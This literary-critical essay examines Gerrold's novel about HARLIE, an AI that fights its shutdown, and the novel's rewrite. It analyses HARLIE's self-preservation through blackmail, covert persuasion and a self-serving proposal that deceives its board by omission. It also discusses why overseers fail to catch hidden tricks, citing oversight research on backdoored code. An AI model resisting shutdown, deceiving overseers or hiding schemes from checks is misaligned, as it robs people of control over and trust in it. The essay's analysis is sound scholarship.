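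*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), reports the experiment closest to HARLIE's quieter ways of influencing people. In this study of 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single, openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot moved opinions by 21 points.

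The gap is partly because the covert chatbot had to wait until its subject came up, while the open one could argue from beginning to end. HARLIE faces the same constraint whenever it hides what it is doing. If it slipped a word in its own favour into its talks with Auberson about love, it could do so only now and then without him noticing. On this evidence, HARLIE would do far better to tell him plainly why it should live and answer his objections, which is mostly what it does in the novel.

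Kroft's case falls in between, because HARLIE hides its identity from him but presumably not its views. If good arguments about physics persuaded him, the results for open conversation are the better guide, and HARLIE's success with him is believable.

The experiments are less informative about HARLIE's matchmaking and its friendship with Auberson. People can revise a view on economic policy in an afternoon, whereas Auberson's attachment to HARLIE has grown over the whole of HARLIE's education. Arranging for two people to meet doesn't depend on argument at all. HARLIE needs them to like each other, which it can't control, and Gerrold makes this part of the plan go more smoothly than matchmaking usually does.

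### What Auberson's word is worth

By the time the board meets, the man who knows HARLIE best is fond of it, owes his happiness partly to it, and is there to plead for it. Even if all his arguments are honest, this changes what the directors can learn from his opinion.

Suppose the directors think HARLIE is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An impartial expert clears 90% of safe machines and 20% of dangerous ones. If that expert clears HARLIE, the directors should raise their estimate that it is safe from 50% to about 82%. An expert who is fond of HARLIE would clear it 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. His approval should raise their estimate only to about 52%, so they learn almost nothing from it.

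So winning over Auberson helps HARLIE less than it seems to. Careful directors would discount Auberson's testimony, and in Novotny's account Dorne and Elzer have made up their minds without it. HARLIE needs someone who has power himself, as Kroft does. The company is also worse off, because it has no other expert to ask. Handley wants HARLIE to survive too, and Elzer, who doesn't, knows too little about the machine for his suspicion to be much use as evidence. The company could have avoided this by having one person bring HARLIE up and another, who did not talk to him every day, decide whether he was safe.

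A warning from Auberson would still be strong evidence that HARLIE was dangerous. The fond expert condemns a dangerous machine ten times in a hundred and a safe one only once. If he condemned HARLIE, the directors should put the chance that it was dangerous at about 91%, slightly higher than if the impartial expert had done so. Auberson's anger at the blackmail is a warning of this kind, since he has the most reason to overlook what HARLIE did. But he confronts HARLIE about it, as a father would, and speaks in HARLIE's favour to the directors.

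## The G.O.D. proposal and the board meeting

Dorne and Elzer put little weight on Auberson's opinion, so HARLIE has to offer the directors something they might want for themselves. It offers them the design for the G.O.D.

### What the machine would do

The reviewer in *Books*, who seems to have read the 1972 text, describes the G.O.D. as an extension of HARLIE's brain that could answer questions about life and the universe. In Novotny's summary, its access to all knowledge would make HARLIE a sort of god to humanity. The hostile *Book Review* of Release 2.0 goes further and describes HARLIE itself turning into the G.O.D. HARLIE does the thinking in all three accounts, so if the company built the G.O.D. and then sold HARLIE's parts, the G.O.D. would lack the brain it was meant to extend.

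The name fits a question that, according to the same critic, comes up near the beginning of Release 2.0, which is whether we must invent God if we can't prove that he exists. Voltaire wrote that if God did not exist, it would be necessary to invent him. He meant a god who keeps people honest because they believe he is watching, whereas HARLIE proposes one that answers questions, a service a company can charge for.

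This is how the plan meets the demand for profit, but it is an odd reply to directors who want to stop spending. HARLIE could have earned money more modestly by selling solutions to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is right. Businesses have many problems roughly like this, such as finding a shorter delivery route. HARLIE could have sold these solutions one at a time, and Elzer could have measured the income from each.

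HARLIE would still have been easy to sell whenever the orders dried up, but selling HARLIE becomes much harder once the company starts building the G.O.D. Suppose the machine costs $200 million, will turn out to be worth $150 million, and is worth nothing half built. The directors should refuse it. But if they discover its true value only after spending half the money, they will finish it, because the remaining $100 million is less than the $150 million they would get. They will also need HARLIE, who understands the design better than anyone. Each payment therefore makes HARLIE safer, even if the machine is a bad investment.

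### Checking 34 miles of paper

The 180,000 feet of specifications explain in minute detail how to carry out the project. At about 1,000 lines a minute, a single fast printer of the period would have needed nine days of continuous running to print their 13 million lines. Novotny thinks HARLIE was too enthusiastic to notice the chaos this would cause in the company and its branches. The chaos may have helped HARLIE, though, because two directors can't quietly drop a proposal that everyone in the company is talking about.

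At 11 inches a page, the plans come to about 196,000 pages. At two minutes a page, which is quick for engineering plans, one reader would need about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Thirty-three readers could finish in five weeks, but each would see only 3% of the plans. Some faults appear only when someone compares two pages, such as one giving the size of a power supply and another giving the load on it. If the company dealt the pages out at random, both would go to the same reader one time in 33. Sorting them by subject would help with the power supply, but not with connections that nobody expected.

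A sample would be quicker, since one person could read 300 randomly chosen pages in ten hours. If one page in a hundred contained a mistake that the reader could recognise, the chance of finding at least one would be about 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to check whether HARLIE is careless, but a very poor way to check whether it is hiding something, because the chance that the sample would include one particular page is about one in 650.

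HARLIE's honesty would not settle the matter either. Novotny observes that nobody knows whether HARLIE is infallible. If HARLIE made only one mistake in every 100,000 lines, the plans would still contain about 130 mistakes.

AI researchers now face the same difficulty when they ask a weaker system to check the work of a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how the weaker side's chances fall as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games against each other and rated them the way chess federations rate players. In one game, the stronger model tried to get code containing a backdoor, or secret way in, past the weaker one. In another, the models argued over which answer to a question was right.

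Engels and colleagues also analyzed a chain of checkers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. They set the gap between the first checker and the last model at 400 rating points, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in eleven games. They calculated that checking would succeed about 52% of the time in the debating game, but only 10% in the backdoor game. These figures come from games between language models and don't apply directly to a company board, but they suggest that the directors had a better chance of judging an argument about the G.O.D. than of finding a trick in the drawings.

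The directors could have learned more by asking how the G.O.D. would be used than by studying its construction. They could have asked who may put questions to it, who sees the answers first, how long the answers take, and whether it works with HARLIE switched off. HARLIE might have lied, but a lie on a single sheet of answers would have been much easier to catch later than an omission from 196,000 pages.

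They could then have paid for a small G.O.D. and had Handley test it, with HARLIE disconnected, on questions whose answers he already knew. If it failed, the company would have lost the price of a small machine. If HARLIE had replied that the G.O.D. could not work without it, the directors would have learned the most important fact about the proposal before they voted. Building in stages would also have kept them from spending half the money before they knew what they were buying.

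A Goodreads reader suspects that Douglas Adams had read the novel before he invented Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because both HARLIE and Deep Thought design their successors. Deep Thought spends seven and a half million years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and answers 42. It is certain the answer is right, but its owners can't use it because they never knew exactly what the question was, so Deep Thought designs a greater computer to find out. Adams was joking, but a board that bought a machine to answer everything might be disappointed in the same way.

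### Four days in the boardroom

The board meeting lasts four days, according to another Goodreads reader. A director who spent all four eight-hour days reading, at 30 pages an hour, would finish 960 pages, about half of one per cent of the plans. The directors therefore have to base their decision largely on whom they believe.

Elzer objects to the cost and, in Release 2.0, also asks whether HARLIE is sane. This is the right question because the directors can't check the plans, so they have no reason to trust them more than they trust HARLIE. If they could check the plans, HARLIE's sanity wouldn't matter. HARLIE's spells of verse also give Elzer some grounds for asking. Auberson is the person best able to answer, but he is HARLIE's advocate.

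In the hostile critic's account of Release 2.0, Auberson tells the board that the G.O.D. will solve all the world's problems with absolutely certain answers. He says that Elzer may not rely on God to manage his business day to day, but that the G.O.D. will manage it. He also says the machine will even be able to tell people what to have for breakfast by calculating the movements of every molecule in the universe.

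The critic compares this to Laplace's demon. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it, and could calculate the entire future from them. A machine could not do this for the whole universe, if only because it would need somewhere to keep its records. If the G.O.D. needed just one molecule to record each molecule outside it, it would have to be as big as the rest of the universe. It could save space by approximating, as weather forecasters do, but then its answers would no longer be certain.

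The breakfast example also leaves out a value judgment. The G.O.D. might be able to predict from facts about molecules what eggs will do to Elzer's arteries, but those facts can't determine whether he should give up eggs for another year of life. Somebody has to decide how much pleasure a year of life is worth. According to the critic, Auberson's standard is the greatest good of the greatest number, and HARLIE hints that it agrees but never fully defends this. If Elzer let the machine manage his business, he would be accepting its standard as well as its calculations.

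Auberson's promises are so large that they can also make the evidence seem unimportant. If the G.O.D. cost a billion dollars and would be worth a trillion, a director might reason that even a one in a hundred chance of success justified the cost. Blaise Pascal argued similarly in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God because they could gain eternal happiness and lose little. But a salesman can promise as large a reward as he likes, so the directors should be more skeptical of larger promises. Auberson is sincere, but he hasn't read all the plans either.

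The directors needed to hear an equally well-informed opponent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either a single AI adviser or two AI systems arguing opposite sides. People who heard the debate were about 10% more accurate overall, although the debate helped sceptics less than people who already held mainstream views.

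Auberson is in effect the board's only informed adviser, because Elzer argues against him without understanding the machine. The company has no second HARLIE to take the other side, but it could have told HARLIE to write the strongest case against its own proposal. Even a half-hearted attempt would have shown the directors where to look for weaknesses.

In Novotny's account of the 1972 plot, the debate hardly matters, because Kroft bullies the board into accepting the proposal. His shareholding lets him do this, since shareholders elect the directors and a large shareholder can often replace them without owning half of the company. For example, if Kroft held 30% of the shares and only 55% of all shares were voted, he would cast more than half of the votes. The directors are supposed to act for all the shareholders, so fear of losing their seats is a bad reason to approve a huge expense. Kroft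 isn't impartial either, since HARLIE is the proof that his life's work succeeded.

In the first version, Kroft's votes save HARLIE at the meeting, and the company's interest in the G.O.D. is likely to protect HARLIE afterwards. Without Kroft, the directors would have shut HARLIE down, as Dorne and Elzer had already decided to do. The argument that shutdown is murder probably didn't change the outcome, since no reviewer mentions a director whom it persuaded. Without the G.O.D., Kroft could still have told the board to keep HARLIE, but he would have been asking the other shareholders to accept a loss, and HARLIE would have been safe only as long as he kept his shares.

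Argument matters more in Release 2.0, where the hostile critic credits the victory to Auberson's speech and doesn't mention Kroft. But even there, the winning argument is about what the G.O.D. will do for the directors and the world, not HARLIE's right to live.

### What HARLIE left out

After the meeting, Auberson learns that the G.O.D. will be useful mainly to HARLIE. One Goodreads reader lost all appreciation of HARLIE because the ending suggested that it might not be what it had seemed.

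Novotny's summary does not explain why people would get so little out of the machine, but the design suggests some reasons. People would have to put their questions through HARLIE, who would understand the answers best and could choose which to pass on. The machine could also be too slow for them. If a hard question took a century to answer, the G.O.D. would be useless to Elzer, but it might suit a computer that expected to still be running by then. In either case, the G.O.D. could meet its specifications and still disappoint the people who paid for it.

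HARLIE may not have written anything false in the plans, and none of the reviewers quotes a false statement about the G.O.D. by HARLIE. Auberson makes the extravagant promises, and HARLIE is at fault for letting him keep making them when it knew whom the machine would mainly serve.

Leaving something out can deceive people as thoroughly as lying. In a 2024 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that silence alone did not break the rule in question, but that a half-truth can. If a child eats a whole cake, not telling his parents is silence, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. HARLIE's proposal is a half-truth. A machine that can solve every problem sounds like one that will solve the company's problems, and HARLIE had every reason to know that the directors would take it that way.

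HARLIE could be excused for not mentioning that it stood to benefit, since everyone knew it was trying to stay alive and a board told about an extension to its brain would expect the extension to be good for it. That doesn't excuse hiding how little would be left for anyone else, which the directors could not have guessed and which bore directly on their vote. A human director who stood to gain from a contract would normally have to tell the board before it voted. Nobody had made such a rule for HARLIE, but it had certainly read enough law to know the reason for one.

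Even so, HARLIE may not have planned everything. Kroft's rescue, which the reviewer in *Books* considers inadvertent, doesn't fit a scheme that HARLIE controlled from the beginning. A machine that tries several things at once can seem afterwards to have planned the result. If HARLIE had four independent ways of surviving, each with a 30% chance of working, there was about a 76% chance that at least one would work, and Auberson would remember whichever worked as the plan. Four schemes would also be harder to guard against than one, because stopping any one of them would still leave HARLIE about a 66% chance.

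Auberson reflects that humanity may need a "new game". The old game is probably solving problems, which has kept people busy throughout history and which HARLIE now proposes to take over. Chess suggests that this need not be a disaster. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but huge numbers of people still play because they enjoy the game and don't need the result for anything. Running a company is different, because shareholders want the result and would accept it from a machine, so executives like Elzer would no longer be paid to do it.

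"Game" may also refer to the contest that just ended, in which HARLIE wanted to survive and the directors wanted their money back. If so, Auberson is admitting that the humans lost, although he himself supported HARLIE. He still can't answer HARLIE's old question about what human beings are for, but until now he could have said that they were needed to solve their own problems.

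## The 1988 rewrite and the book's readers

### What Gerrold changed

Auberson's thought that humanity needs a "new game" comes at the end of both versions of the novel. Two people on Goodreads mention a new ending in the 1988 rewrite, but one says they haven't read it and the other puts a question mark after the idea. In both Novotny's summary of the 1972 plot and the critic Greg Gauthier's hostile *Book Review* of Release 2.0, HARLIE survives and gets its G.O.D. Gauthier leaves out Kroft's bullying of the board, but he was writing about philosophy and may not have thought a shareholder's votes worth mentioning.

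According to Gauthier, Gerrold admits in his preface to the new version that he rewrote much of the dialogue, and he advises readers to avoid the original. Gauthier gives no reason for this advice. Gerrold was 28 when the first version came out and 44 when the second did, and like many novelists he may have been embarrassed by his early work.

One Goodreads reader was enjoying the original "immensely" in February 2022. Eighteen months later, after reading the preface and the rewrite, she was glad to have forgotten the original. D J Rout, a Goodreads reviewer who read the reissue in April 2026, was as curious about the original as Eden had been and wanted to see how Gerrold had first handled memory and computing power. Anyone interested in the history of computer viruses has to ignore Gerrold's advice, because his claim to have written about them early depends on the original.

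BenBella Books, which reissued the rewrite, calls it an "expanded edition". The 1972 paperback had 279 pages, and Author Wars' *When HARLIE Was One (Release 2.0)* lists the Bantam paperback of the rewrite at 287, plus thirteen pages of front matter. Page counts depend on type size, but these suggest that Gerrold mostly reworked existing conversations.

He also changed what HARLIE's name stands for. The 1972 name included "Life Input Equivalents", which suits a machine that learns about the world only through its inputs and scrambles them to see what will happen. In 1988 this became "Lethetic Intelligence Engine". "Lethetic" is not an ordinary English word. It looks related to the Greek *lethe*, forgetfulness, and to *aletheia*, truth, which some philosophers have taken to mean bringing out what was hidden. Either meaning would suit a machine that keeps secrets from its overseer. "Human Analog"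 stayed, so HARLIE is still a copy of a person, and the idea that it copied our wish to live along with our other traits is equally plausible in both versions.

The name a reader gives HARLIE doesn't always show which edition they read. The Goodreads reader who hadn't read the rewrite uses the 1988 name, probably because the site prints it at the top of the page. Another reader of the original mixes the old and new names.

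The updated technology would make more difference to HARLIE's chances. A common modem in 1988 sent about 240 characters a second, eight times as many as in 1970. HARLIE could have sent a novel of 400,000 characters in under half an hour. Sending the million-book library would have taken about 53 years, down from more than four centuries in 1970. That is still impractical, but HARLIE could have sent a program the size of a few novels overnight. There were also far more computers to call, since millions of people now had one at home.

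The rewrite apparently still covers computer viruses, since a Goodreads reader of the "late 80's version" lists them among its subjects. The explanation must have struck its first readers differently than it struck readers in 1972, when viruses hardly existed. By July 1988, when Release 2.0 came out, viruses were spreading between personal computers on floppy disks, and the Internet worm was four months away. A reader in 2018 found that, despite the update, the book had long passages explaining what everyone now knows.

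The new dialogue probably does the most to change how HARLIE comes across. In "Oracle for a White Rabbit", HARLIE and Auberson both type in capitals, like a telegram. Rout describes the conversations in the rewrite as set out rather like a play, which gives HARLIE's lines the same standing as Auberson's. Another Goodreads reader noticed that Gerrold had added little typed gestures, like the grins people now put between asterisks. These make it easier to feel that HARLIE is a person, but they aren't evidence that it is one. A human smile can reveal a feeling because it is partly involuntary, but HARLIE chooses to type a grin, so Auberson learns nothing about its feelings from it.

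If Gerrold added HARLIE's blackmail in 1988, it would be a much bigger change, since a machine that writes letters and makes proposals is easier to forgive than one that threatens people. But the only evidence that he added it then is that Novotny doesn't mention it.

### Critics and later readers

The science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon reviewed the novel for *Galaxy*, in the issue that Author Wars dates to January-February 1973, and wrote that it "carries a good freight of social and psychological insight". *Galaxy* was not a neutral venue, since it had published all four HARLIE stories, but Sturgeon knew the subject. In his best-known novel, *More Than Human* (1953), several outcasts combine into a single mind that is powerful before it has a conscience. HARLIE, who has ethics but no morals, is in a similar position.

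John Clute, who signed the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Gerrold, is less enthusiastic, finding in the novel "an air of profundity not wholly justified by the content". He thinks the rewrite tells the story better and updates the technology, but does not make the AI significantly more sophisticated.

Clute has a point, because Gerrold had newer ideas to draw on by then. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks of simple artificial neurons from examples, by measuring the error in the network's answer and adjusting each connection according to how much it contributed to that error. This method would have suited a machine that grows up through experience, and given Handley a better reason for not understanding what he had built. The reviewers of Release 2.0 describe nothing like it.

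A one-star reviewer on Goodreads complains that Gerrold never commits to one question, moving from sentience to love to truth to sanity without settling any of them. This is partly unfair, since the directors ought to care about all four. They need to know whether HARLIE is conscious before they can say what shutdown would do to it, and whether it is truthful and sane before they rely on its plans. But the reviewer is right about the plot, in which the board's vote doesn't depend on any of the answers.

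The rewrite also reached *Dungeons & Dragons* players. Author Wars lists a review by John C. Bunnell in the November 1988 issue of *Dragon*, a magazine about role-playing games. The forum writer (un)reason (2009), who was reading every issue in order for *Let's read Dragon Magazine*, calls the novel a "nicely updated rerelease" and a good early example of a story in which computers become sentient and use their power over the world, an idea he says is common by now. It is hard to tell how much of this is Bunnell's opinion and how much is (un)reason's, but neither seems to have minded the changes.

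The book averages about 3.9 out of five on Goodreads. Of some 1,250 ratings, 62% are three or four stars and only 8% are one or two, which contradicts one reader's impression that people rate the book either very highly or quite poorly, with few in between. Readers of both versions post on the same page, so the ratings don't indicate which one people prefer.

Rout compared HARLIE with the machines in two later novels, Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) and Joseph Delaney and Marc Stiegler's *Valentina: Soul in Sapphire* (1984). He found HARLIE more interesting than P-1 but nowhere near as engaging as Valentina, and he thought the solution to HARLIE's dilemma very simplistic. He read the three books to test his idea that intelligent computers and self-aware software are different things. The difference matters for HARLIE because his owners want to sell his parts, and software can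 move to another computer.

The rewrite reminded another reader of *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's novel about a man who becomes a genius through surgery and then feels his intelligence slipping away. She thought HARLIE's story was funnier and weaker, but had some of the same melancholy. Both characters know they are going to lose their minds, though only HARLIE can do anything about it.

While Eden was reading, Google engineer Blake Lemoine made the news for his belief that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient. Lemoine published a conversation in which LaMDA wrote that it had a deep fear of being turned off. When he asked whether that would be something like death, LaMDA replied that it would be exactly like death. Google rejected his conclusion and dismissed him the following month.

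Eden calls Gerrold's story "perennially prescient", and the resemblance to LaMDA is striking. But Lemoine introduced the comparison with death in his question, and LaMDA had learned to converse from enormous amounts of human writing, in which frightened people usually say yes to such questions. Auberson has better evidence about HARLIE. It writes to Kroft and designs a vast machine without anyone suggesting either, so he can judge it by what it does as well as by what it types. Its actions are good evidence that it wants to go on running, but weaker evidence that it is afraid, since a machine with no feelings could have made the same plans.

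### Whether HARLIE's victory is good news

Gauthier thinks Gerrold meant the ending as a triumph in which mankind moves up a level. On this reading, directors who cared only about money have lost to a mind that wants to solve everyone's problems. The one-star reviewer also found Gerrold optimistic about science.

Gauthier considers the same events a warning. The G.O.D. would work out what people need and how to provide it, leaving them no problems to solve and no decisions to make. He grants that this is an original twist on *Frankenstein*, since the creature would destroy mankind by looking after it too well. He argues more broadly that every such story comes down to a choice between love and power, and that "Harlie chose power". He has good evidence for this, since HARLIE blackmails people while claiming to want to serve them, and it goes ahead with a machine that will cut it off from Auberson,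 the nearest thing it has to a father.

The second piece is weaker than it looks. If the board had rejected the G.O.D., it would probably have shut HARLIE down, which would have ended the friendship too, so HARLIE's choice doesn't show that it valued the machine over the friendship. Gauthier could reply that HARLIE drew up the plans itself and might have offered the directors something smaller. That reply is fair if HARLIE knew while designing the machine how lonely it would be, but Gauthier brings up HARLIE's unhappiness only after the vote. If HARLIE realized this only then, it made a mistake, and the mistake doesn't show that it preferred power.

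Gauthier identifies with Elzer about as much as with Auberson, but Elzer's reasons were better than Gauthier allows. Elzer objected to the cost, and if Novotny is right that the G.O.D. will be useful mainly to HARLIE, the stockholders are about to pay for an enormous machine that does little for them, and Elzer was right about the money as well. That doesn't justify selling HARLIE's parts, since Elzer could have voted against the G.O.D. and kept HARLIE.

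A Goodreads reader who gives no verdict thinks Gerrold shows an AI that may become humanity's master, tells readers only that this is inevitable, and leaves them to decide whether it is bad. Eden also writes of an "inevitable ratchet". But the plot of the 1972 version hardly supports calling the outcome inevitable. HARLIE wins because one shareholder, Kroft, happens to own enough of the company and like HARLIE's letters. If Kroft had sold his shares the year before, Elzer would have got his way.

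The 2019 blog reviewer enjoyed the ending and thought it might offend both the religious and the anti-religious, which he calls "a curious feat". He doesn't explain why, but believers may dislike seeing a company order a god from a set of plans, and unbelievers may object when the most rational character in the book decides that a god would be useful.

In a line about religion that a Goodreads reader copied from the original, HARLIE wants a system "that will help a person cope with life, not death", on the grounds that death can then take care of itself. This can be reconciled with HARLIE's fight to stay alive if HARLIE means the death that comes to everybody. Brooding on death from old age is a waste of time because nobody can prevent it, but HARLIE can do something about Dorne and Elzer's plan to shut it down.

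### HARLIE in Gerrold's later novels

HARLIE lasted far longer than the company had planned. In the Star Wolf novels, a space-war series that began with *Voyage of the Star Wolf* (1990), Earth's navy routinely installs a HARLIE to run its warships, although the original machine couldn't show a profit. The word "engine" in the 1988 name suits this role.

Because there are now many HARLIEs, nobody could sell them all off for parts in one meeting, but an enemy could destroy any one of them along with its ship. A warship's HARLIE therefore wants much the same thing as its crew, at least in battle, which was never true of the first HARLIE and its directors. Its overseers could also compare one HARLIE with another, as Auberson never could, but they would learn less than they might hope, since machines built to the same design could well keep the same secrets. The old charge of slavery is also more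 serious here, unless somebody asks each new HARLIE whether it wants to go to war.

Gerrold also put HARLIE into a trilogy for younger readers that begins with *Jumping Off the Planet* (2000) and follows three brothers whose father takes them away from Earth. This HARLIE is small enough to hide inside a toy monkey. It is in danger because it is so valuable, and powerful people pursue the boys to get it. HARLIE is also supposed to appear in the fifth book of *The War Against the Chtorr*, Gerrold's series about an alien invasion. The fourth book came out in 1992, and SF Encyclopedia's entry, updated in March 2024, still listed the fifth as unpublished.
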